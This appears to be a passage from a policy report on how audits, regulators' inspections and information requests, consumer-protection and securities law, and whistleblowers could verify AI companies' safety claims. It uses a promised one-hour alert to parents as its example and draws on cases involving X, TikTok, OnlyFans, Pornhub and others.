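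| Tell the police about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | 81% | 14% | 5% | 0% |

These figures show that auditors do give bad marks to the companies that pay them. Even on police reports, where most services passed, auditors found significant delays, slow manual sorting of cases and keyword lists that missed threats.

It's less clear how much testing auditors do before giving a good mark. For most of these duties, the Act requires prompt action but doesn't set a number of hours, so auditors need another benchmark. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports used benchmarks the platforms had defined themselves. KPMG found that the audit reports didn't consistently say whether the auditors had tested the company's controls, examined real cases or done both for each duty. Readers therefore can't always tell whether the auditors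 timed any cases before concluding that a company acted promptly. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) also found significant problems in how auditors of 19 services verified the companies' transparency data.

The EU's hate-speech code came within the audits' scope in the second round. It gave auditors a more precise claim to test, because companies commit under it to reviewing at least half of certain notices within 24 hours. On the commitment about reviewing and removing reported content, the auditors of YouTube and LinkedIn based their opinions on their earlier ones about the Act's general rules on reporting content. Facebook and Instagram received no opinion on this commitment. None of these opinions includes the share of notices the company reviewed within 24 hours.

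The share of positive opinions on individual duties rose from 72% in the first round to 79% in the second. The companies may have improved, the auditors may have become more lenient, or the four newly audited services may have changed the average. In Gujarat, researchers could distinguish honest reports from false ones because someone else had measured the same chimneys. Nobody systematically repeats the DSA audits, so the rate of false passes is unknown.

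Auditors were particularly cautious about the broad duties to assess and reduce serious risks to society. According to Albert, they mostly checked whether a company had documented a process and avoided judging whether it should have acted differently. A one-hour limit is easier to audit because it leaves less room for interpretation. But in Gujarat, auditors reported false readings despite precise limits, until someone started checking their work.

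### How X changed its auditor

FTI's first audit of X was the only one of the 19 to contain negative opinions on those broad duties. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the risks from its recommendation system, content moderation and advertising. X said it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but it didn't produce that assessment. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, arguing that the European Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI.

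X then hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an industry group that in many cases advises auditors not to give an opinion on a duty while the Commission is investigating the company over it. The group says this is because the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear being sued if the Commission later contradicts them. BDO followed the advice and gave no opinion on duties for which FTI had given negative opinions. On December 5, 2025, days after the second round of audits came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, following an investigation that began in 2023.

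The Act allows companies to change auditors, and other EU audit rules require it periodically. Nobody outside X knows why it made the change. FTI's work was also open to criticism. KPMG, a competitor, said in its review of the first round that it was unclear what standard the audits of X and Wikipedia's owner had used, while most others followed ISAE 3000. Even so, X replaced a critical auditor with one that was likely to withhold its opinion.

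Because auditors withhold opinions, an audit is least informative about the duties where regulators already suspect a problem. According to Albert, the Commission had not formally addressed this practice as of December 2025. Withholding opinions also makes the overall results hard to compare. KPMG found that BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, although none of BDO's opinions on individual duties was negative. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion.

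### The 2026 round and ChatGPT

Companies began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026, and some reports were still missing on December 1. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that Pornhub again refused to check every visitor's age, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. FTI, the auditor it pays, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The opinion was independent, but it didn't change the company's policy.

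OpenAI will need an auditor too, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The first services designated had up to 16 months to complete an audit. If the same limit applies to ChatGPT, its first audit is due around the end of 2027.

That audit may not cover alerts to parents. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the new duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, but that it's uncertain how far they apply to ordinary chats, where a teenager is more likely to disclose a crisis. Even if chats are included, the auditor will be checking OpenAI's legal duties, which don't include the one-hour target. The target might come up as one of OpenAI's measures for reducing risks to minors, but the auditor could then confirm that the measure exists without timing any alerts.

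### What AI companies have promised

AI companies' own commitments to outside review are weaker than the EU's rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, based partly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, in which a company's own staff independently check whether it follows its rules. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%. Its policy committed it to outside reviews, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, not of whether the results were good. Such a review could confirm that a company had a plan for staffing its queue at night without checking how many alerts were answered late.

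The scores measure what the companies had written down by 2025, and a company may do more or less in practice. The policies also deal with catastrophic risks, such as the use of AI to make biological weapons, so even a thorough audit of one wouldn't check how long a reviewer takes to get to a teenager's flag.

When AI companies let outsiders see private information, they usually negotiate a separate contract each time, Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. The public rarely sees the terms, and the company can strongly influence when the review happens, what it covers and whether anyone publishes the results. A company could therefore commission three reviews and publish only the most favorable one, and readers wouldn't know about the other two unless it had announced all three beforehand.

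### Ways to make auditors less dependent

| Remedy | Main cost | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator or independent body assigns the auditor | Needs a law or the company's consent | Auditors gain nothing from a reputation for leniency |
| Companies pay into a shared fund at fixed rates | Administration, and higher fees if current ones are too low | The auditor's pay doesn't depend on pleasing the client |
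| The company must change auditors every few years | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems | Weak if the company chooses the replacement |
| A second team repeats part of the audit | Perhaps a fifth more work for a 20% check | Strong, if the cases are random and the auditor can't predict them |
| Auditors are liable for false opinions | Higher fees and insurance | More careful work, but also more refusals to give an opinion |
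| The company publishes the full report | Low, apart from removing sensitive details | Outsiders can compare methods, auditors and years |

The first two and the repeat checks were part of the Gujarat experiment. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from lower pollution, though they call these figures far from definitive. A similar estimate for alerts to parents would be even more speculative, because nobody knows how many teenagers a faster alert would protect.

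Requiring companies to change auditors regularly looks like a weak safeguard on this evidence. Gujarat limited audit firms to three years at a plant, but false reports were still common. X's case shows that a change of auditor can also remove a critical one. Rotation would help more if someone other than the company chose the replacement. In the United States, three former heads of the stock-market regulator supported compulsory rotation in 2002, after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it.

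Repeat checks would be fairly cheap for a narrow claim. Suppose an auditor examines 300 flags and wrongly passes ten late ones. If a second team then picks 60 of the 300 at random, the chance that it finds at least one of the ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89

or about 90%. If the auditor had wrongly passed only three, the chance would be about 50%. An auditor who expected such a check every year would take a considerable risk by hiding even a few late cases. The second team should choose its cases after the auditor has submitted the results, and should report to someone other than the company.

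Liability is harder to get right, since the DSA auditors' reluctance to give opinions during investigations suggests that fear of legal trouble can make auditors say less. Brundage and colleagues recommend a separate body to oversee AI auditors, similar to the one Congress created in 2002 for the auditors of public companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to AI companies, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditors.

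Publishing the full report is probably the easiest remedy. Outsiders could see what changed at X only because the Act makes companies publish the reports from both rounds. OpenAI would have to remove anything that could identify a teenager or help users evade the classifier, but it could still publish the definitions, the sample size and every type of exception.

### The companies' case for choosing

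AI companies have good reasons to want a say in who audits them. Their auditors may see details of unreleased models, the settings of safety classifiers and, in this case, conversations in which teenagers discuss suicide. Each additional firm with access could leak some of this information.

Expertise is also scarce. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms to assign, but far fewer firms could audit an AI company. An accountant who has never worked with a classifier may not think to ask for its raw output, and could miss every flag lost before it reached the review queue. Learning a company's systems also takes time, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where this learning is expensive. A company that chooses its own auditor can also start without waiting for a new law.

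Confidentiality is a stronger reason to vet auditors carefully than to let companies choose their own, because an assigned auditor can sign the same agreements and work under the same restrictions as one the company picked. An independent body could keep a list of vetted auditors and let the company reject any with a documented conflict of interest or security problem. It could then assign one of the others for three years at a fee set in advance, and the company couldn't dismiss that auditor over a bad result.

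The shortage of experts is a more serious obstacle. If only two or three firms are qualified, assigning one at random changes little, and all of them may hope for other work from the same few AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form teams or subcontract to cover the skills they lack. For a claim as narrow as the one-hour alert, a company could also keep its chosen auditor and let a university recheck 60 cases. Most of that work is comparing times in logs, which doesn't require an expert in AI.

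## What can regulators inspect, and what happens if a claim is false?

If OpenAI withholds the classifier's raw output, an auditor can refuse to sign but can't make the company hand it over, whereas a regulator often can. Depending on the country, a regulator can demand records under threat of a fine, question staff under oath, and enter offices, sometimes without warning.

### What an inspector could do on a Saturday night

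The European Commission gained investigative powers over ChatGPT when it designated the service in August 2026, and it shares supervision with Ireland's media regulator, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*. Article 69 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission inspect the premises of a very large platform or search engine. Its officials can examine and copy records on any medium, as *Power to conduct inspections* sets out. They can also question any member of staff, according to a related regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Staff don't answer under oath, but the Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover for giving false or misleading information.

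The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and take sworn testimony, and lying to it under oath is a crime. It doesn't normally visit offices without warning. In the UK, the Online Safety Act allows Ofcom to enter premises, under a warrant if necessary, and to require a company to demonstrate its systems remotely in real time. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Act covers AI tools that search several websites. That would include ChatGPT's search function, but not necessarily its ordinary chats.

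Remote viewing would work well for checking a one-hour promise. An official could log in at 11 p.m. on a Saturday chosen at random, count the open flags and note the age of the oldest. An inspector on site could also count the reviewers on duty, copy the log before anyone had time to edit it, and ask reviewers separately what they do when the queue gets too long.

Inspecting an office helps only if the reviewers work there. OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company, but its reviewers may work elsewhere. The Commission can't raid an office in San Francisco, though it can still demand the records.

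### Does surprise matter?

Some of the best-known evidence on surprise inspections comes from drug factories. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rarely warns American factories of an inspection, but for years it usually gave foreign ones weeks of notice. From early 2014 to mid-2015, it tried inspecting factories in India with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reports in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections leading to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%.

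Managers at a Ranbaxy factory in Toansa expected inspectors on a Monday, but the inspectors came on the Sunday. According to Eban, they found workers backdating documents for the visit. With another day, the workers might have finished, and the inspectors would have seen tidy records.

The FDA didn't randomly choose which factories got surprise inspections, so the 60% may overstate the effect. The trial also changed who arranged the inspectors' travel, and some of the inspectors were unusually good at spotting manipulated data.

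In a randomized trial in Denmark, however, Lars Ehlers and colleagues (2017) assigned 12 public hospitals to surprise inspections and 11 to announced ones, and found no significant difference in their compliance with 113 indicators. Perhaps a hospital can't change its standing procedures in a few weeks, even though a factory can backdate a document in minutes.

Even a surprise inspection can change how people work once it starts. Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena (2017) studied unannounced accreditation visits at 1,984 American hospitals and found that 7.03% of patients admitted during the week of a visit died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the weeks before and after. The difference is small, but it suggests that staff work more carefully when inspectors are present.

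A review queue is more like the Indian factory than the Danish hospitals, because a company with a week's warning could schedule extra reviewers for Saturday night and close the backlog in bulk. Altering last January's response times would be much harder if the company had already lodged digests of its log with an outsider. Unannounced inspections are therefore most useful for checking staffing and the current backlog, and less important for checking old records covered by those digests.

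### How Ofcom learned that two companies' answers were wrong

Regulators send written questions far more often than they send inspectors. In July 2023 Ofcom required TikTok to say how many people used Family Pairing, a tool that lets parents link their account to a teenager's and control some of the teenager's settings. TikTok supplied daily figures for April to June, which Ofcom planned to publish in a report on child safety.

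The figures were wrong, and TikTok discovered the problem itself. According to Ofcom's *Final Decision* (2024), a TikTok team noticed anomalies in the tracking system on November 10. Ofcom had already asked TikTok to confirm the accuracy of the information Ofcom intended to publish. TikTok replied on November 13, asking Ofcom to keep the data confidential but raising no concern about accuracy. The team told a second TikTok team about the anomalies on November 18, and TikTok told Ofcom on December 1, less than two weeks before publication. Ofcom had to remove the data from its report.

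TikTok said it had never intended to provide inaccurate data. The corrected figures support this, because they were higher than the originals and made its safety tool look more popular. But TikTok did not supply them until March 2024, and it could not produce accurate data for one question. Ofcom fined it £1.875 million, after a 25% discount for settling.

The error at OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography, lasted much longer. The site estimated new users' ages from a selfie, and anyone who didn't appear older than a set "challenge age" had to prove their age another way. Its operator, Fenix, told Ofcom in 2022 and again in 2023 that the challenge age was 23, but it had been 20 since November 2021. Fenix learned this from its technology supplier on January 4, 2024, and told Ofcom 18 days later (Ofcom, 2025).

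Ofcom had already published the false threshold in its own report in October 2022. It fined Fenix £1.05 million, after a 30% discount. In *Investigating OnlyFans' compliance with its duties to protect under-18s from restricted material* (2024), Ofcom says it made no finding when it closed a separate line of inquiry into whether the age checks properly protected children.

Ofcom didn't detect either error. It could demand an answer, but it relied on the company to check that the answer was right. It could have tested the age threshold by asking the supplier for the setting. A false response time would be harder to catch this way, because there may be no supplier who knows the true figure.

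The threat of a fine seems to encourage companies to report their own errors. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with a statutory information request* (2023), TikTok's penalty would have been significantly higher if it had not reported the error. But refusing to answer can be cheaper than admitting a serious failure. In February 2026 Ofcom fined a pornography company £1.35 million for having no age checks and only £50,000 for not responding to an information request (Ofcom, 2026). A company with very slow response times might prefer the smaller fine, unless the regulator kept raising it.

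### What Australia's regulator obtained

Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has gotten companies to disclose the kind of figures that Josh Golin of Fairplay wants from OpenAI. X told the regulator that since Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, it had cut its trust and safety staff by a third and its safety engineers by 80%. It had also more than halved the number of moderators it employed directly, according to eSafety's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. X's figures also showed that its responses had slowed by about 20% for reports of hateful posts and 75% for reports of hateful direct messages.

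These are still the company's own figures, and X has had to correct at least one answer to the regulator. eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices* records that, after eSafety published X's response to another notice, about child sexual abuse, X said its answer about detecting abuse in livestreams was wrong because of "an inadvertent error".

X also left parts of that notice unanswered. It argued in court that it had no duty to respond, because eSafety had sent the notice to Twitter, Inc. in February 2023, shortly before that company merged into X Corp. It lost the case and the appeal. In May 2026 it admitted the breach, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp (Civil Penalty)* (2026), and the court ordered it to pay A$650,000. eSafety's *X Corp penalised after failing to fully comply with transparency notice* reports that the judge called this "near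 the maximum". A company the size of X can easily afford that penalty, and X had delayed the outcome by three years.

The regulator turned to chatbots in October 2025. It sent notices to four companies that make AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. They faced penalties of up to A$825,000 a day if they ignored them, according to Digital Watch's *Australia demands answers from AI chatbot providers over child safety*. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives the number of people working on safety at each company on September 30, 2025:

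| Company | Safety staff | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | 16 moderators, 5 engineers and 16 others |
| Chai | 6.5 | Engineers and moderators, some part-time |
| Nomi | 0 | Seven employees in total, who share safety work |
| Chub AI | 0 | Withdrew from Australia |

A regulator can make an AI company reveal how many moderators it has, but that number means little without their workload. Character.AI confirmed 5,333 user reports about child sexual abuse, self-harm or pornography between July and September. That is about 333 per moderator, or five per working day, not counting the reports that moderators dismissed or anything that software flagged.

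eSafety also asked how often the companies' detection tools made mistakes. Chub AI didn't know. Nomi had stopped recording the error rates of some of its tools, and Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low. A legal demand can't produce a figure that nobody has kept, so it helps if the law also requires companies to keep records.

### Must OpenAI publish its staffing in the EU?

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish how many people moderate content in each official EU language, along with their qualifications and training. OpenAI doesn't have to publish this for ChatGPT, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and the Act's paragraph on staffing, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, mentions only platforms. OpenAI could still publish the number voluntarily.

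As a search engine, ChatGPT still has to publish moderation data. Its first report is due within two months after the extra duties start to apply, which will be by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The report will include the median time for handling notices from outsiders, but as in OpenAI's earlier reports, the median won't show how long a teenager's flag waits. Some smaller companies already publish this median with a plain statement about human review. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, states in its report for the first half of 2025 that people review such notices manually.

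The Commission could ask for that time directly, if its powers extend to ordinary chats. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine note that these are only some of ChatGPT's users. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which suggests that ordinary chats could fall outside its powers. But OpenAI must assess risks from "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as one. The alerts would then be relevant, because the risks OpenAI must assess include harm to minors and to users' mental well-being.

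Designation also lets approved outside researchers request internal data from OpenAI to study these risks or judge whether its protections are adequate. A university could ask for the times of prompts, flags, decisions and alerts, but not the conversations themselves. OpenAI would probably object that alerts belong to the chat function, and a regulator would have to decide.

A company can remove confidential details from the risk and audit reports it publishes under the Act, but it must send regulators the complete versions and explain the cuts. The Commission may therefore soon have details about OpenAI's review teams that parents don't. If the Commission finds that a company has breached its duties, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

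### When a false safety claim is illegal in the United States

A false claim about a chatbot can be illegal in the United States even if no law mentions chatbots, because the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

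The FTC has challenged a company's claims about moderation. NGL Labs ran an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers and advertised "world class AI content moderation" that would filter out bullying. In July 2024 the FTC and the Los Angeles District Attorney alleged that the claim was false and that harmful messages were common. They also accused NGL of sending users fake messages. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to anyone under 18, but it disputed many of the allegations about its young users.

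The Pornhub case is a closer parallel to a queue of unread flags. In 2025 the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof wrote that, according to internal documents from 2020, users had flagged more than 700,000 videos on the site. The company didn't necessarily review a video until it had at least 16 flags. In September 2025 the FTC and the state of Utah accused Pornhub's owner, Aylo, of deceiving users about its efforts to keep out child abuse and nonconsensual videos. Aylo settled and agreed to pay Utah $5 million.

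The FTC has also acted over a false claim of human monitoring. In 2014, after reports that employees had misused riders' data, Uber announced that it closely monitored and audited access to that data. The FTC alleged that Uber stopped using its monitoring system less than a year later and then rarely checked. Uber may well have meant the claim when it made it, but the claim stayed public after the work had stopped. An AI company that cut its review team could end up in the same position if it left its old promises on its website.

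In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and Google's owner Alphabet, to explain how their chatbots affect children. Its questions included how they monitor for harm and enforce their own rules. Such an inquiry often ends in a general report and doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the FTC can use what it learns to open a case.

### Would "we aim to" be a defense?

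If alerts to parents often took longer than an hour, OpenAI's lawyers would say that the company had stated a goal, not a guarantee. They could add that courts treat vague boasts as "puffery" that no sensible person relies on, and that OpenAI's help page warns parents not to expect real-time monitoring.

This defense would sometimes work. If the company had scheduled enough reviewers, sent 85% of alerts on time and was trying to reduce the remaining delays, its statement of intent would be true. A parent whose alert took three hours would have reason to complain, but probably not a strong deception case.

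Calling a response time a goal is a much weaker defense if the company knows it can't meet it. Suppose a company says "we aim to notify parents within an hour," but its internal dashboard shows that half of all alerts take more than ten hours and that nobody reviews flags at night. A reasonable parent would assume that an alert normally arrives in about an hour, or at least that the company had organized its work to make this possible. The FTC judges the overall impression, and it expects companies to have evidence for specific claims before they make them. An hour is too precise to be puffery, and a warning on a help page may not correct the impression that an interview on national television gave.

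Two of OpenAI's other statements are harder to defend as goals. Its spokesperson later said it had "committed" to the hour, and Lauren Jonas said employees review all flagged content. Jonas's claim would be the easiest for a regulator to test, because a log with thousands of unread flags would disprove it.

Proving any of this would require the dashboard, the staff schedules and the emails in which managers discussed them. The outside tests by Common Sense Media might give the FTC a reason to open an investigation, but they couldn't show what OpenAI's managers knew.

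### State attorneys general and families

Every US state bans deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can investigate without waiting for federal regulators. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals and had advertised a rate of severe errors below one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. The company denied wrongdoing and paid nothing, but it agreed to explain how it calculates such figures. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character.AI under the state's consumer protection law, and according to a PYMNTS headline, Florida's attorney general has opened an investigation into OpenAI.

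Families can also sue under many of these laws, but it is harder for them. In California, for example, a private plaintiff suing under the unfair competition law must have lost money or property. A parent with a free account who received a late alert may have lost neither, however serious the consequences. An attorney general doesn't need to show such a loss.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. Operators must have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must refer those users to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must also report to the state each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

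The annual report will provide some of the first regular data on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, but it won't cover human review. A referral means that the chatbot displays a hotline number, which software can do in a second. The law doesn't require anyone to read the conversation or notify a parent, and it sets no deadline for either. It's also debatable whether ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, because the definition depends on whether a system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time.

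### Claims made to investors

A listed company that misleads investors about its safety work can face enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and lawsuits from shareholders. The main antifraud rule also applies when a private company sells shares. The false statement must matter to a reasonable investor, and a claim about one chatbot feature might not. It would matter more if the company presented fast human review as its answer to lawsuits over suicides, because those lawsuits could be very expensive.

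American law gives companies some protection for statements about the future. "We aim to review flags within an hour" might qualify if the company also warned investors of specific reasons it could fail. The protection doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering or statements about the present, such as "employees review every flag."

Cautious wording can mislead. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data "may" be misused when it already knew it had been. A warning that reviews "could be delayed" is similarly misleading if the company knows they're late every weekend.

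### Laws on the most advanced AI

Several new laws require the companies that build the most powerful AI models to manage the risk of disasters.

| Law | Start | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a similar framework and report incidents within 72 hours |
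| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable models, and report serious incidents |

The American laws mostly don't cover the review of ordinary users' conversations. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of event count, such as help with a biological weapon. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, which killed eight people, would fall far below the threshold, as would a teenager's suicide.

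SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risks and about whether a company follows its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI lied about how staff review conversations on making a biological weapon, it could break this rule. A lie about alerts to parents would break it only if OpenAI had included those alerts in its framework, but the version it published in April 2025 deals with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

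The same problem could limit the audits in Illinois. An auditor who checks whether a company follows a framework on catastrophic risks has no particular reason to examine the queue of self-harm flags. A legislature could pass a fairly short amendment requiring companies to publish response times for flags about a threat to someone's life, and requiring auditors to check those times.

The EU AI Act goes further in one respect, because a single death can count as a serious incident. Under the code of practice that OpenAI and other developers have signed, a company should report a death within ten days of learning that its model was involved. If a teenager died after the company missed a flag, the report might lead the Commission to ask how long the flag had gone unreviewed. Such an investigation would follow a death, so it would not be a regular check on whether alerts arrive on time. The company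 might also argue that its review team, not its model, had failed.

### What insiders can reveal

Employees often tell investigators what to ask, as the doctors in Phoenix and the whistleblowers at an English ambulance trust did. A reviewer at an AI company could tell a regulator that managers leave "deprioritized" flags out of the figures, and the regulator could then demand those records.

SB 53 bars companies from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. These protections cover only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and they generally leave out contractors. A reviewer who reports that flags about self-harm go unread also isn't describing a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

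Other laws fill part of the gap. California protects employees in general if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, and a deceptive claim to parents would be one. An employee who reports only that the queue is dangerously long may not be protected, because a long queue isn't illegal in itself. It is safest to connect the problem to a public promise, for example by reporting that the company says it reviews every flag but doesn't.

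People who report securities fraud to the SEC can receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties if those exceed $1 million. The FTC has no comparable program, so an insider has less incentive to report a company for misleading parents than for misleading shareholders.

Confidentiality agreements can also keep people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares, and the company released former staff from the promise. Two months later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had discouraged employees from talking to regulators. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to do so.

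It can be very hard for outsiders to tell whether a company dismissed someone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired a vice president who opposed its plans to allow erotic conversations for adults. She had told colleagues that the company couldn't keep this material away from teenagers well enough. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague and said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false". Both sides may have evidence they can't publish. A court or regulator could examine it, but that can take years, and a reviewer thinking of speaking up has to decide without knowing the outcome.

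Reviewers also have to protect the privacy of the people whose conversations they read. They can still give a regulator useful evidence, such as the number of open flags, the age of the oldest flag and the number of people on shift, without disclosing what any teenager wrote.
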